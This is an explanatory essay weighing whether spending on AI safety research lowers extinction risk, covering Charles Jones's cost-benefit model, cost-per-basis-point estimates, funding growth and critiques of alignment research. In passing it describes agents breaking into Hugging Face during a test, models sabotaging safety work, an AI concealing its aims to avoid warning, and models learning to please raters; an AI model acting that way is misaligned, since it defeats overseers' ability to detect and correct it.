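# Does spending on AI safety reduce the risk of human extinction?

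## What the cost-benefit case assumes about spending

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Economists and philosophers have argued that the world should spend far more on it than it does. The core of their argument is an expected loss, which is the chance that AI kills everyone multiplied by the value of what would be lost. Because so much would be lost, even a small chance makes the expected loss far larger than most budgets.

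Spending on AI safety is worth something only if it changes the chance of extinction, so the multiplication needs a third term for the size of that change. Some critics say that spending hardly changes the risk, or that nobody knows how much it does. This is an objection about tractability, which means how much of a problem a given amount of extra money or work solves. Other critics say that spending may raise the risk, because work that funders intend for safety can also make AI systems more capable and bring powerful AI closer. One of their examples is an early philanthropic grant to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

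Both objections concern marginal spending, the next dollar added to what people already spend. A field can have done a great deal of good and still have little use for another million dollars. Both also depend on the counterfactual, what would have happened without the grant or the research. If another donor would have paid for the same project, the grant only freed that donor's money for something else.

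The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers, puts its 2025 AI safety grants at roughly $400 million, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, and $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), the next wave of funding depends on shares in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, so the grants will come from the companies whose systems the grantees examine.

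### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments already use, is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any concern for distant generations. The Stanford economist Charles Jones turned this argument into a model that estimates how much spending is justified.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI carries a risk of that size over the next decade or two, spending several percent of GDP a year to remove it looks reasonable.

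To remove it, though, the spending has to work. Jones writes the chance of extinction as a function of spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx)

Here x is what each person spends, N is the number of people, and δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones sets δ0 at 1% and treats the risk as a single danger that arrives at the end of T years, with T = 10. The share of the risk that spending can remove is φ. The first term, (1 − φ)δ0, stays the same however much anyone spends. The second term shrinks as spending grows, quickly at first and then more slowly.

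How quickly spending reduces the risk depends on α. Because α is hard to picture, Jones replaces it with ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate (αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ)). In his baseline, half of the 1% risk is removable (φ = 0.5) and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that (ξ = 0.5), lowering the risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

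In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption now and safety. Spending more on safety improves the person's chance of living out the rest of their life. Spending is optimal when the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as it would be if spent on consumption. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at 180 times a year's consumption, or about 120 times after allowing for discounting and the ten years before the danger arrives. With these values, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about one and a half years' GDP in total. This lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

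Jones used the same baseline of 15.8% in the January 2025 draft and the March 2025 paper, and his August 2025 slides have the same calibration and simulation results. His wording has become more careful. In January, he wrote that, on a rough calculation, spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", but by March he wrote that it "could be optimal". In the abstract of his chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a University of Chicago Press volume, he writes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the scenarios. After developing the 2025 model, Jones went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic as a paid employee, according to the author's note to a later article, which 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese in *AI与我们的经济未来*.

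### When the best amount is zero

The same model can also give an answer of nothing. Because the risk curve is steepest at the start, the first dollar does more good than any later one. If the first dollar is not worth its cost, no other dollar is, and the best amount to spend is zero. Jones reduces this to a short test. Spending nothing is optimal when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value, in years of GDP, of the lives endangered by the removable part of the risk. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half (a φ five times lower), WTP falls to 0.12 and the product to 0.6. The product also falls to 0.6 if ξ is five times lower. Both values are below 1, so the best policy in the model is to spend nothing, even though the size of the risk and the value of a life are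 unchanged.

| Assumption | ξ × T × WTP | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (δ0 = 1%, φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5) | 3.0 | 15.8 |
| Starting risk δ0 = 0.5% | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| φ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| φ = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ξ = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The drop near the bottom of the table is abrupt. The test above is an approximation, but Jones also gives the exact form. With his other baseline values, spending stops being worthwhile at a φ of about 0.12 or a ξ of about 0.15. So the United States should spend 5.9% of GDP a year if the removable share of the risk is 20%, and nothing if it is 11%. No one can currently tell whether the share is 20% or 11%.

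Jones deals with the uncertainty by running the model ten million times, with parameters drawn at random each time. The starting risk ranges from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with every value in a range equally likely. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. If the starting risk can go as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs where it is zero falls to 12.8%.

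Jones assumed the ranges for φ and ξ without data on past safety spending and its results. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 expresses ignorance of the true value, so the 33.1% is not the probability that safety spending is a waste. Someone who thought φ was probably below 0.2 would draw from a different range and get many more runs in which the best amount to spend is zero, and nothing in the model could show that they were wrong. The average over the ten million runs is also not the right budget for a real government, which has to choose one amount without knowing the true parameters. In each run, the spender knows them and picks the best amount accordingly.

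Jones acknowledges that his estimates depend heavily on how effective the spending is. The paper's abstract makes the 5% figure conditional, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment", and an August slide on the Covid comparison includes the line "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" The rough calculation that leads to 1.8% of GDP requires a figure for the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones puts it at 0.01% or above because that "seems plausible", and the figure has a question mark on the slides. He doesn't specify what the money would buy. The closing slide lists effective strategies among the open questions, with slowing down to invest in safety research and concentrating on narrow AI as candidates.

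Jones is somewhat less cautious in interviews. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026), who wrote up the research for Stanford's business school. Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which is over 700 times what Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety in 2025. The comparison is useful only for showing that current spending is very small on Jones's scale, so the next dollar spent today is nearly the same as the first dollar in his test. Whether the right number is bigger than current spending still depends on φ and ξ.

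Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) assume even more in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare a world with risky AI to one in which humanity pays every year for a good outcome that is certain. They find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid a risk of around 1%. Their figure measures what safety would be worth if it could be bought, not how much a given sum would reduce the risk. It therefore cannot by itself support their conclusion that underinvestment in alignment research (technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is "colossal".

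People who repeat the argument tend to leave out its condition about effectiveness. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) was posted in October 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. It compared Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP with the little over $100 million that the world was then thought to spend on AI safety, and concluded that the United States alone should be spending 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. One forum reader, who had not read Jones's paper, objected that the summary left out the amount of risk reduction per dollar, and asked what Jones had assumed for it. The paper does cover this, through the values Jones assumed for φ and ξ, and the reader was right that the argument depends on it.

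Another reply compared this spending with other uses of the money. The $10 million value of a life is a figure the American government uses to decide whether a regulation is worthwhile. A private donor can save a life through the best global health charities for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less. The post's author answered that Jones was addressing policymakers in their terms. That seems right, but a project that easily passes Jones's test could still be a poor use of a philanthropist's donation. To compare it with the alternatives, donors need an estimate of risk reduction per dollar, and several people have published such estimates.

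### Spending that could do harm

The forum reader who asked about risk per dollar also feared that $100 billion a year from a government could leave the world in more danger than no money would, a possibility that cannot be represented with φ and ξ. People who work on reducing AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse.

Jones's model rules out the possibility that safety spending raises the risk of extinction, because he defines that risk, δ(x), as a decreasing function of spending. With φ between 0 and 1 and ξ between 0 and 0.99, the curve can slope down steeply, slope down gently or, at the very edge, lie flat, but it can never slope up. So spending doesn't raise the chance of extinction in any of the ten million runs, and the 33.1% of runs that end at zero are cases where the benefit was too small to cover the cost.

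Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, presented *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in the summer of 2025. Lashkari praised Jones's paper as bold and transparent but asked whether safety investment and AI development are really separate choices, since most of the measures that experts propose against catastrophic risk also affect how AI develops. Jones had studied how much AI to use in a 2024 paper and how much to spend on safety in the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper assumes that income grows on its own and that safety spending has no influence on the pace of AI, so its model leaves out any speed-up that safety spending might cause.

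A small change to Jones's test shows how much the assumption matters. The calculation that follows is an illustration added here, not a result of Jones's, and it uses his approximation. Suppose that spending lowers the risk along his curve with probability p, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit of the first dollar is then p times the original benefit minus (1 − p) times that benefit, which is (2p − 1) times the original. The baseline product of 3 shrinks by the same factor:

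3 × (2p − 1) > 1, so p > 2/3

To justify spending anything, a funder who otherwise shares Jones's baseline views would have to be about two-thirds sure that the money helps. At p = 0.6, help is still clearly more likely than harm, but the product is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which fails the test. The exact form of his condition is a little more lenient, with a baseline product of about 4.2 and a break-even point of about 0.62, but a p of 0.6 still falls short.

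If the harm would be twice as large as the help, rather than equal to it, the break-even value of p rises to about 0.78. If the harm would be half as large, it falls to about 0.56. The value of p can also differ between projects. A grant to study how to detect deception in AI models may deserve a very different value from a grant to a company that builds them, and a funder can choose between the two grants.

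Raising the stakes moves the break-even point closer to one half, but never below it. In a variant of Jones's model that gives some weight to one future generation, the value at risk triples and optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the illustration, the same change triples the product to 9 and lowers the break-even point to about 0.56. If a funder thinks the money is more likely to do harm than good, higher stakes strengthen the case against spending it.

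## How much risk reduction a dollar is said to buy

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, rates the world's problems by how much an extra year of work or an extra dollar would achieve. In about 2017 it gave AI risk a rating that includes an explicit guess about tractability. Other people have since estimated the cost of reducing existential risk, which covers human extinction and any equally permanent disaster. Their figures differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, partly because they are estimates of different things.

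### The 80,000 Hours ratings

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

good done per dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% more resources per dollar)

The first factor is scale. The second is solvability, which 80,000 Hours measures as the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, since a dollar adds proportionally more to a small field than to a big one. Each factor gets a logarithmic score, in which two more points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. A solvability score of 8 means that doubling the effort would solve the whole problem, a score of 4 means it would solve 1%, and a score of 0 means 0.01%. A one-in-ten chance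 of solving the whole problem counts the same as being certain to solve 10% of it.

The organisation scored solvability qualitatively until February 2017, when it switched to the doubling question. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced the switch, puts the gain from doubling the effort at 10% to 100% for an easy problem and 1% for a problem where progress is slow.

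In the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk, Wiblin gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The scores are based on a 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe within a century, $10 million a year of funding, and a judgement that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. Staff who had interviewed researchers and donors in the field made that judgement.

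The 1% is a share of the existing risk, so if that risk is 1% to 10%, the reduction is 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points, or 1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If another $10 million buys that reduction, each basis point costs $1 million to $10 million. If the doubling has to last ten years to have its effect, each basis point costs $10 million to $100 million.

Hilton's longer 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours put the risk of an existential catastrophe at around 10%, the number of people working directly on it at around 300, and spending in 2020 at around $50 million. The older profile gave a number for solvability, but the summary of Hilton's profile instead called the problem "moderately tractable". Hilton added that 80,000 Hours was highly uncertain and that other people's assessments varied enormously.

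In the comments, a reader asked how likely it was that the recommended work would make things worse. The reader pointed out that nobody can run randomised trials of AI safety work, so even the direction of its effect is uncertain. The work might speed up AI development or give AI companies an unearned reputation for safety. A colleague answering for Hilton replied that people who try to achieve something tend to make progress towards it overall, even if they sometimes set it back by mistake. The colleague added that companies were racing ahead with AI regardless, so doing nothing was unlikely to be the best option. The colleague accepted that the difficulty of telling what works makes the problem less tractable, but didn't find this decisive. The reader partly agreed, and named kinds of safety research that AI companies would want for their own products.

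The colleague's principle gives some reason to think that help is more likely than harm, but a funder who shares Jones's baseline views would have to be about two-thirds sure that the spending helps. The principle also works best where people discover their mistakes quickly, and the reader complained that in AI safety they often don't.

A later profile, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, calls the work "neglected and tractable". It cites a 2023 survey in which most of the AI researchers who responded thought alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but it also lists many technical and political approaches that many experts find promising. The profile argues that, with so much at stake, more people should work on the problem even if the chance of success is low. Whether that is right depends on how low the chance is, since a one-in-a-hundred chance justifies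 a much larger budget than a one-in-a-billion chance.

A footnote in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a newer estimate. It suggests that although AI is less tractable than global health, 10,000 determined people could plausibly lower the risk by 1%, which would be at least as good as saving 80 million lives. Since 80 million is 1% of everyone alive, this must mean a full percentage point, or 100 people per basis point. The footnote gives only the headcount, but if each person is paid $70,000 to $150,000 a year for ten to forty years, a basis point would cost between $70 million and $600 million.

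### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described a different kind of estimate in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. A foundation that plans to give away its whole fortune can estimate how much good its last dollar will do when spent on the least valuable grant it will ever make. A grant today should do more good per dollar than that, or the foundation should keep the money. Open Philanthropy's estimate for grants meant to protect the long-term future was about $200 trillion per world saved.

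Nobody proposed to spend $200 trillion. Cotra's team had looked at spending billions of dollars for a small reduction in risk, and divided the cost by the size of the reduction. Saving one whole world means taking the risk from 100% to zero, so the conversion is:

1 world saved = 100 percentage points = 10,000 basis points

$200 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $20 billion per basis point

The programme was research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy picked it because it seemed robust and could absorb a lot of money, and because the foundation wanted to know whether long-term causes could use its whole fortune if necessary. Cotra called the estimate conservative and said that work on AI risk currently looked more cost-effective. The $20 billion is therefore a lower bound on the value of long-term giving in general, not the price of AI safety.

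Even as a floor, $20 billion per basis point of extinction risk is not obviously a good deal for people alive today. In a population of eight billion, reducing the risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $25,000 each. That is far below the value American regulators put on a life, but five times what the best global health charities spend to save one, so a donor would need to give some weight to future generations to prefer spending on AI safety.

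### What others would pay

Around the same time, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much money people would give up to avoid a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older study commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, collects the answers. A forum member called Linch said $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Another, Khorton, said $3.5 billion, and the study's author had said more than $70 billion, both based on the value of saving people alive today.

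Linch estimated what a basis point costs at the margin, while the other two estimated what it is worth, which can be far higher. The study's author compares this to buying headphones. Good headphones might be worth $6,000 to someone who could get them no other way, but that person would be foolish to pay that much when an excellent pair sells for under $500. The author suspects that confusing cost with worth has inflated valuations of long-term projects. Someone choosing between AI safety projects needs to know the lowest available price.

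The study then proposes three prices of its own, including a bargain price and a maximum. The bargain price assumes that donors have $3 billion to $15 billion in total and that the total existential risk is 7% to 30%. If spending all of that money removed all of that risk, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million, so any project that costs less per basis point deserves enthusiastic funding. The maximum is based on an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. That project would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and one that costs more is probably a gross waste.

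The third price is the only one based on an estimate of what AI safety work has achieved so far. It assumes that the AI safety community has cut existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, and that 300 to 10,000 people have worked on it for 3 to 7 years, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year. The result is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. It depends almost entirely on the assumed risk reduction. In a footnote, the author explains that the reduction was "not completely insignificant" and definitely below 5%, and that 2% seemed a reasonable upper bound. SoGive's editor thought it could be higher. The author also left out the possibility that the community had done harm, reasoning that technical research is relatively harmless, but admitted that it isn't clear the community's overall effect has been positive.

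The same guesses in this model also give very different estimates depending on how the results are averaged. The median price is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion because the community achieved almost nothing for its money in some of the simulated cases. A donor with a fixed budget should instead average the risk reduction per dollar, which gives 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or one basis point for every $7.4 million.

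The study also cites an estimate from Rethink Priorities, a research group that built a model for comparing causes. The model's default settings assume that spending $8 billion to $20 billion would cut existential risk by 0.6%, with some chance of a negative outcome, which the study does not quantify. The study mistakenly converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. A cut of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the settings imply $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Rethink Priorities offered the settings to illustrate how to compare causes, not as a price that funders should accept.

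| Estimate | Main assumption and its basis | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, AI risk | Another $10M removes 1% of a 1–10% risk; staff judgement | $1M–10M |
| 80,000 Hours, AI risk | 10,000 people remove one percentage point; a guess, with pay and years of work added here | $70M–600M |
| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, AI safety community | Risk already cut by 0.01–2%; the author's guess | $1.8M–1.25B |
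| Rethink Priorities, all existential risk | $8B–20B removes 0.6 percentage points; default settings | $133M–333M |
| Linch, all existential risk | Gut feeling about available grants | $100M–1B |
| Bargain price, all existential risk | $3B–15B removes the whole risk; hypothetical | $5.4M |
| Highest sensible price | Worldwide mobilisation removes a 100% risk; hypothetical | about $3B |
| Khorton, worth of a basis point | Value of people now alive | $3.5B |
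| The study author's earlier answer, worth of a basis point | Value of people now alive | over $70B |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar, pandemics | Conservative estimate for faster responses to pathogens | $20B |

Jones's baseline is more pessimistic than any of these. In it, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces the risk by 25 basis points, which is over $1 trillion per basis point.

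### Why nobody can check the figures

The SoGive study considered ten ways to put a price on risk reduction. It immediately ruled out a controlled trial, like those that test a drug by giving it to some patients and not others, because nobody can create several copies of the world and fund AI safety in half of them. Dividing the credit fairly among funders, researchers and officials would be even harder, because it would require a separate world for each combination of contributors.

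Whether humanity survives the century is a single outcome, and it will be very weak evidence about the size of the risk. Survival is about equally likely at a risk of 10% and a risk of 9.9%. Changes in risk estimates over time do not help much either. 80,000 Hours put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 10% when the world was spending about $9 million a year on preventing one, and at around 10% in 2022, after spending had risen to around $50 million. The spending may have done nothing, or the estimate might have been higher without it.

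Funders therefore look at intermediate outputs such as papers, laws and trained researchers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, gives the example of MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the programme produces AI safety researchers, but it doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field anyway. The SoGive study suggests finding this out by comparing applicants who barely got in with applicants who barely missed. Even with a perfect count of the extra researchers, someone would again have to guess how many basis points of risk reduction they produce.

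Otherwise funders use expert judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, spends around an hour evaluating each grant, according to the SoGive study. Hazell describes a more thorough process at Coefficient Giving but adds that many of the funder's most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have to take them on trust. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, accepts in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that it is much harder to know whether you are making progress on AI risk than on global health. Todd hopes that many small safety improvements, none of them sufficient, will add up to a large one.

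People who make these estimates know they are weak, but argue that a funder who approves one grant and rejects another is already acting as if the first buys more per dollar. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people see the assumptions and challenge them. 80,000 Hours adds that the differences between problems are often so large that even inaccurate measurements could be a better guide than intuition alone.

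The first half of this is right, and I think most critics would agree. Readers can catch the arithmetic slip above, for example, only because the inputs are on the page. The second half depends on the errors being smaller than the differences. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their scores differ by four points, which is a factor of 100. But among the table's estimates for AI safety alone, the highest price is over a thousand times the lowest.

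### More money than grantmakers

All of these prices depend on how much the field already spends, which is changing quickly. Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026, wrote that grantmakers had directed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety in 2025 and would probably direct over $1 billion in 2026. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. By September it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

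Far more money may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give almost $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers giving to all causes, and nobody has promised any particular share of it to AI safety.

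Grantmakers disagree about whether good projects could absorb even a small share. Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time, and recalled Coefficient Giving turning down plausible proposals, or leaving them in a queue, because nobody had time to assess them. Hazell concluded that grantmakers are in short supply and that hiring more would also persuade donors to give more. Hazell was arguing for grantmaking as a career and was about to start another grantmaking job, but Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, also named staff capacity as the bottleneck. Favaloro added, however, that when the team checked what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. In July 2026 the magazine Asterisk held a public discussion with Berger about the coming money, and Asterisk's *What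 should we do about all this AI money?* lists among its questions whether there are enough talented people to absorb it.

80,000 Hours expects returns in a field to diminish roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. The price of a basis point then rises in proportion to spending. For example, if the risk is Hilton's 10% and each doubling removes Wiblin's 1% of it, every doubling buys 10 basis points. A basis point then costs $1 million when the field spends $10 million a year, $5 million at $50 million, and $100 million at $1 billion. If a tenth of the projected $40 billion went to AI safety, the price would be $400 million.

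If reducing the risk further is expensive, that doesn't necessarily mean the world should spend less on it. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* illustrates this with two people who disagree about a risk. One thinks a small team could deal with it, so early recruits are extremely useful and later ones are useless. The other thinks each recruit does a tenth as much good but that the work would stay useful for far longer, and so wants perhaps 10,000 times as much total investment.

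For a private donor, the comparison with global health still matters. At $100 million per basis point, AI safety would save a present life for $125, against roughly $5,000 at the best health charities. The estimate of 1% per doubling could be forty times too high before the cost per life was equal. Even if the money could do as much harm as good, the donor would need to be only a little over 51% sure that it helps for AI safety to match those charities. Fortyfold is a wide margin by ordinary standards, but the estimate could be wrong by that much. It came from a staff judgement in about 2017, when the whole field spent less in a year than Coefficient Giving now grants in two weeks.

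## What extra alignment research adds, and how it could backfire

Estimating the effect as, for example, 1% per doubling means treating AI safety as a single good that funders can buy more of. Critics have described how extra funding for alignment research could achieve nothing or do harm. The funded researchers may choose problems that don't matter, or do work that AI companies would have paid for themselves. Their results may also make AI more capable or lead its developers to take more risks.

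### Choosing the problems that are easy to solve

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of his field was working on the wrong things. He compared it to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is a selection effect. Imagine two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with its sensors. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He has some toy results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, but its effect on human survival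 is very hard to measure. Across a whole field, this leaves most people working on easy problems, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race and also needs a safety strategy will adopt whichever theory of alignment is easiest to reconcile with racing.

This matters for extra spending because funders judge projects by the papers and trained researchers they produce, which is what Bob supplies. If Wentworth is right, a bigger budget spent in the same way mostly buys more of Bob's work. But Wentworth's essay assumes that the field has gone wrong and links to other essays for the argument. He also allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

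OpenAI researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in every field is poor, but a few people make progress anyway. Many experts on language and vision once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but neural networks led to today's AI. Wentworth answered that his complaint was more about which work gets attention than about how much work is bad. He also agreed with Gao that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

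A reviewer of Wentworth's essay called much of the work it criticises "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer has a point, since money spent on a vital problem achieves nothing either if nobody can make progress on it. Wentworth answers that some people can make progress, mostly those with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and that the field recruits too few of them. The reviewer says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of the people who go through MATS.

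Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticizes a "pragmatic" style of alignment research in which people justify a project by its expected effect at the margin (*What just happened?*, 2026). He argues that the future could go in so many ways that someone who wants to do prestigious work can usually find a scenario in which it helps. Much of the essay is a history of how such reasoning advanced capabilities at three leading companies. Ngo concludes that "alignment research" no longer refers to something reliably good for the world, and that he can't defend promoting the field as a whole. He would support research that aims at deep scientific understanding, if done by people who have shown integrity.

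Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed answer. His team studies, among other things, how people can supervise AI systems on work that is hard to check. Marks thinks Ngo has the science backwards, because practical applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones, and a field that judges progress by argument alone will fall for fads.

Marks said he would have made the same choices as the researchers Ngo criticises, but conceded that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. He also thinks alignment progress will almost inevitably help AI companies sell their products, because many of the products' most visible faults are alignment faults. But he objected that Ngo had counted the costs of past research and taken the benefits to be close to zero. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't.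 They write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they are useful for tasks whose results nobody can score automatically.

Marks partly credits alignment research for this. He hopes each generation of models can help make the next one safe. If they can, making a model even slightly less inclined to sabotage safety work is worthwhile. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a study of whether models can do some alignment research themselves.

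Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of them down to luck. He added that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened without the research. If so, he can't show that the research did harm, and he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad. His argument better supports discounting researchers' own accounts of their impact, which is a problem for funders because they rely heavily on expert judgement.

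### Work that companies would do anyway

AI companies need some of the benefits Marks lists in order to stay in business. A company whose models cause damage can expect lawsuits, regulation and a worse reputation, so companies have a commercial reason to fund safety research until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If a charity supplies research that a company would have paid for, the company can spend less on safety and will probably put the savings into capabilities.

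Companies do pay for this kind of research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate AI research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that arise after release, such as bias, has declined. This doesn't show that a company would have paid for any particular project that a charity funds, and corporate teams may employ people charities trained. But if companies would have done nine-tenths of a project anyway, each basis point of risk reduction costs ten times as much as the project's results suggest.

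Governments and the public also react to the AI failures they see. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR reported in August. An incident like this gives companies a much stronger reason to spend on safety. The spending reduces failures, people worry less, and the pressure to spend fades. Safety effort then settles at whatever level seems adequate given the failures people have noticed. If a charity pays for work that prevents small, visible failures, companies and governments respond by doing less, and total effort ends up roughly where it would have been. The charity might even do harm by preventing a frightening but survivable failure, if such a failure is needed to bring about a treaty while humans can still stop AI from taking over.

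*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) gives a more pessimistic version of this argument. A climber who falls from four feet will probably be fine, but if chalk improves her grip, she climbs higher, and her eventual fall could kill her. In the same way, a safety measure may postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument assumes that a failure will eventually happen. If research can prevent it, or if people use the delay to learn how, the safety measure is worth having.

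A good reply to the thermostat argument is also that people can only react to failures they can see and survive. An AI system that behaves well while hiding its aims would give no warning, so everyone could settle on far too little effort. Companies and governments may also react late or fix only a problem's symptoms. Researchers who care about extinction might do the same job better than researchers who only need a product to pass its tests. So charity-funded research probably replaces some but not all corporate effort, and nobody has measured how much.

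The objection largely does not apply to some kinds of work. AI companies have little commercial reason to develop ways to verify a treaty that limits AI, or to pursue long-shot alignment research that would matter only for much more powerful systems. Neither kind of work hides today's failures. Political advocates can even make a visible failure more useful by having a plan ready when politicians want one. The objection partly applies to research that demonstrates misbehaviour, which raises awareness but may also lead companies to fix a problem before it causes a public incident.

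The long shots include the hard problems that Wentworth wants people to work on, where his critics expect the least progress. A funder who avoids work that companies would do anyway will often have to accept worse odds of success.

### Safety research that improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main example of alignment research that made AI more useful. People rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew billions of dollars into AI.

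In 2023 Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't very important to that success. Ngo quotes him as saying the effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations, without any ratings. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's earlier model InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a version of it trained with RLHF to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger.

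That comparison is weaker evidence than Ngo suggests. He says the larger model had already been trained on good examples, which would make the comparison a fair test of Christiano's claim, but OpenAI wrote only "GPT-3". If OpenAI meant the plain model, the result shows that further training helps, but not whether ratings work better than examples. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also pointed out that InstructGPT had probably learned to give answers that those particular raters liked.

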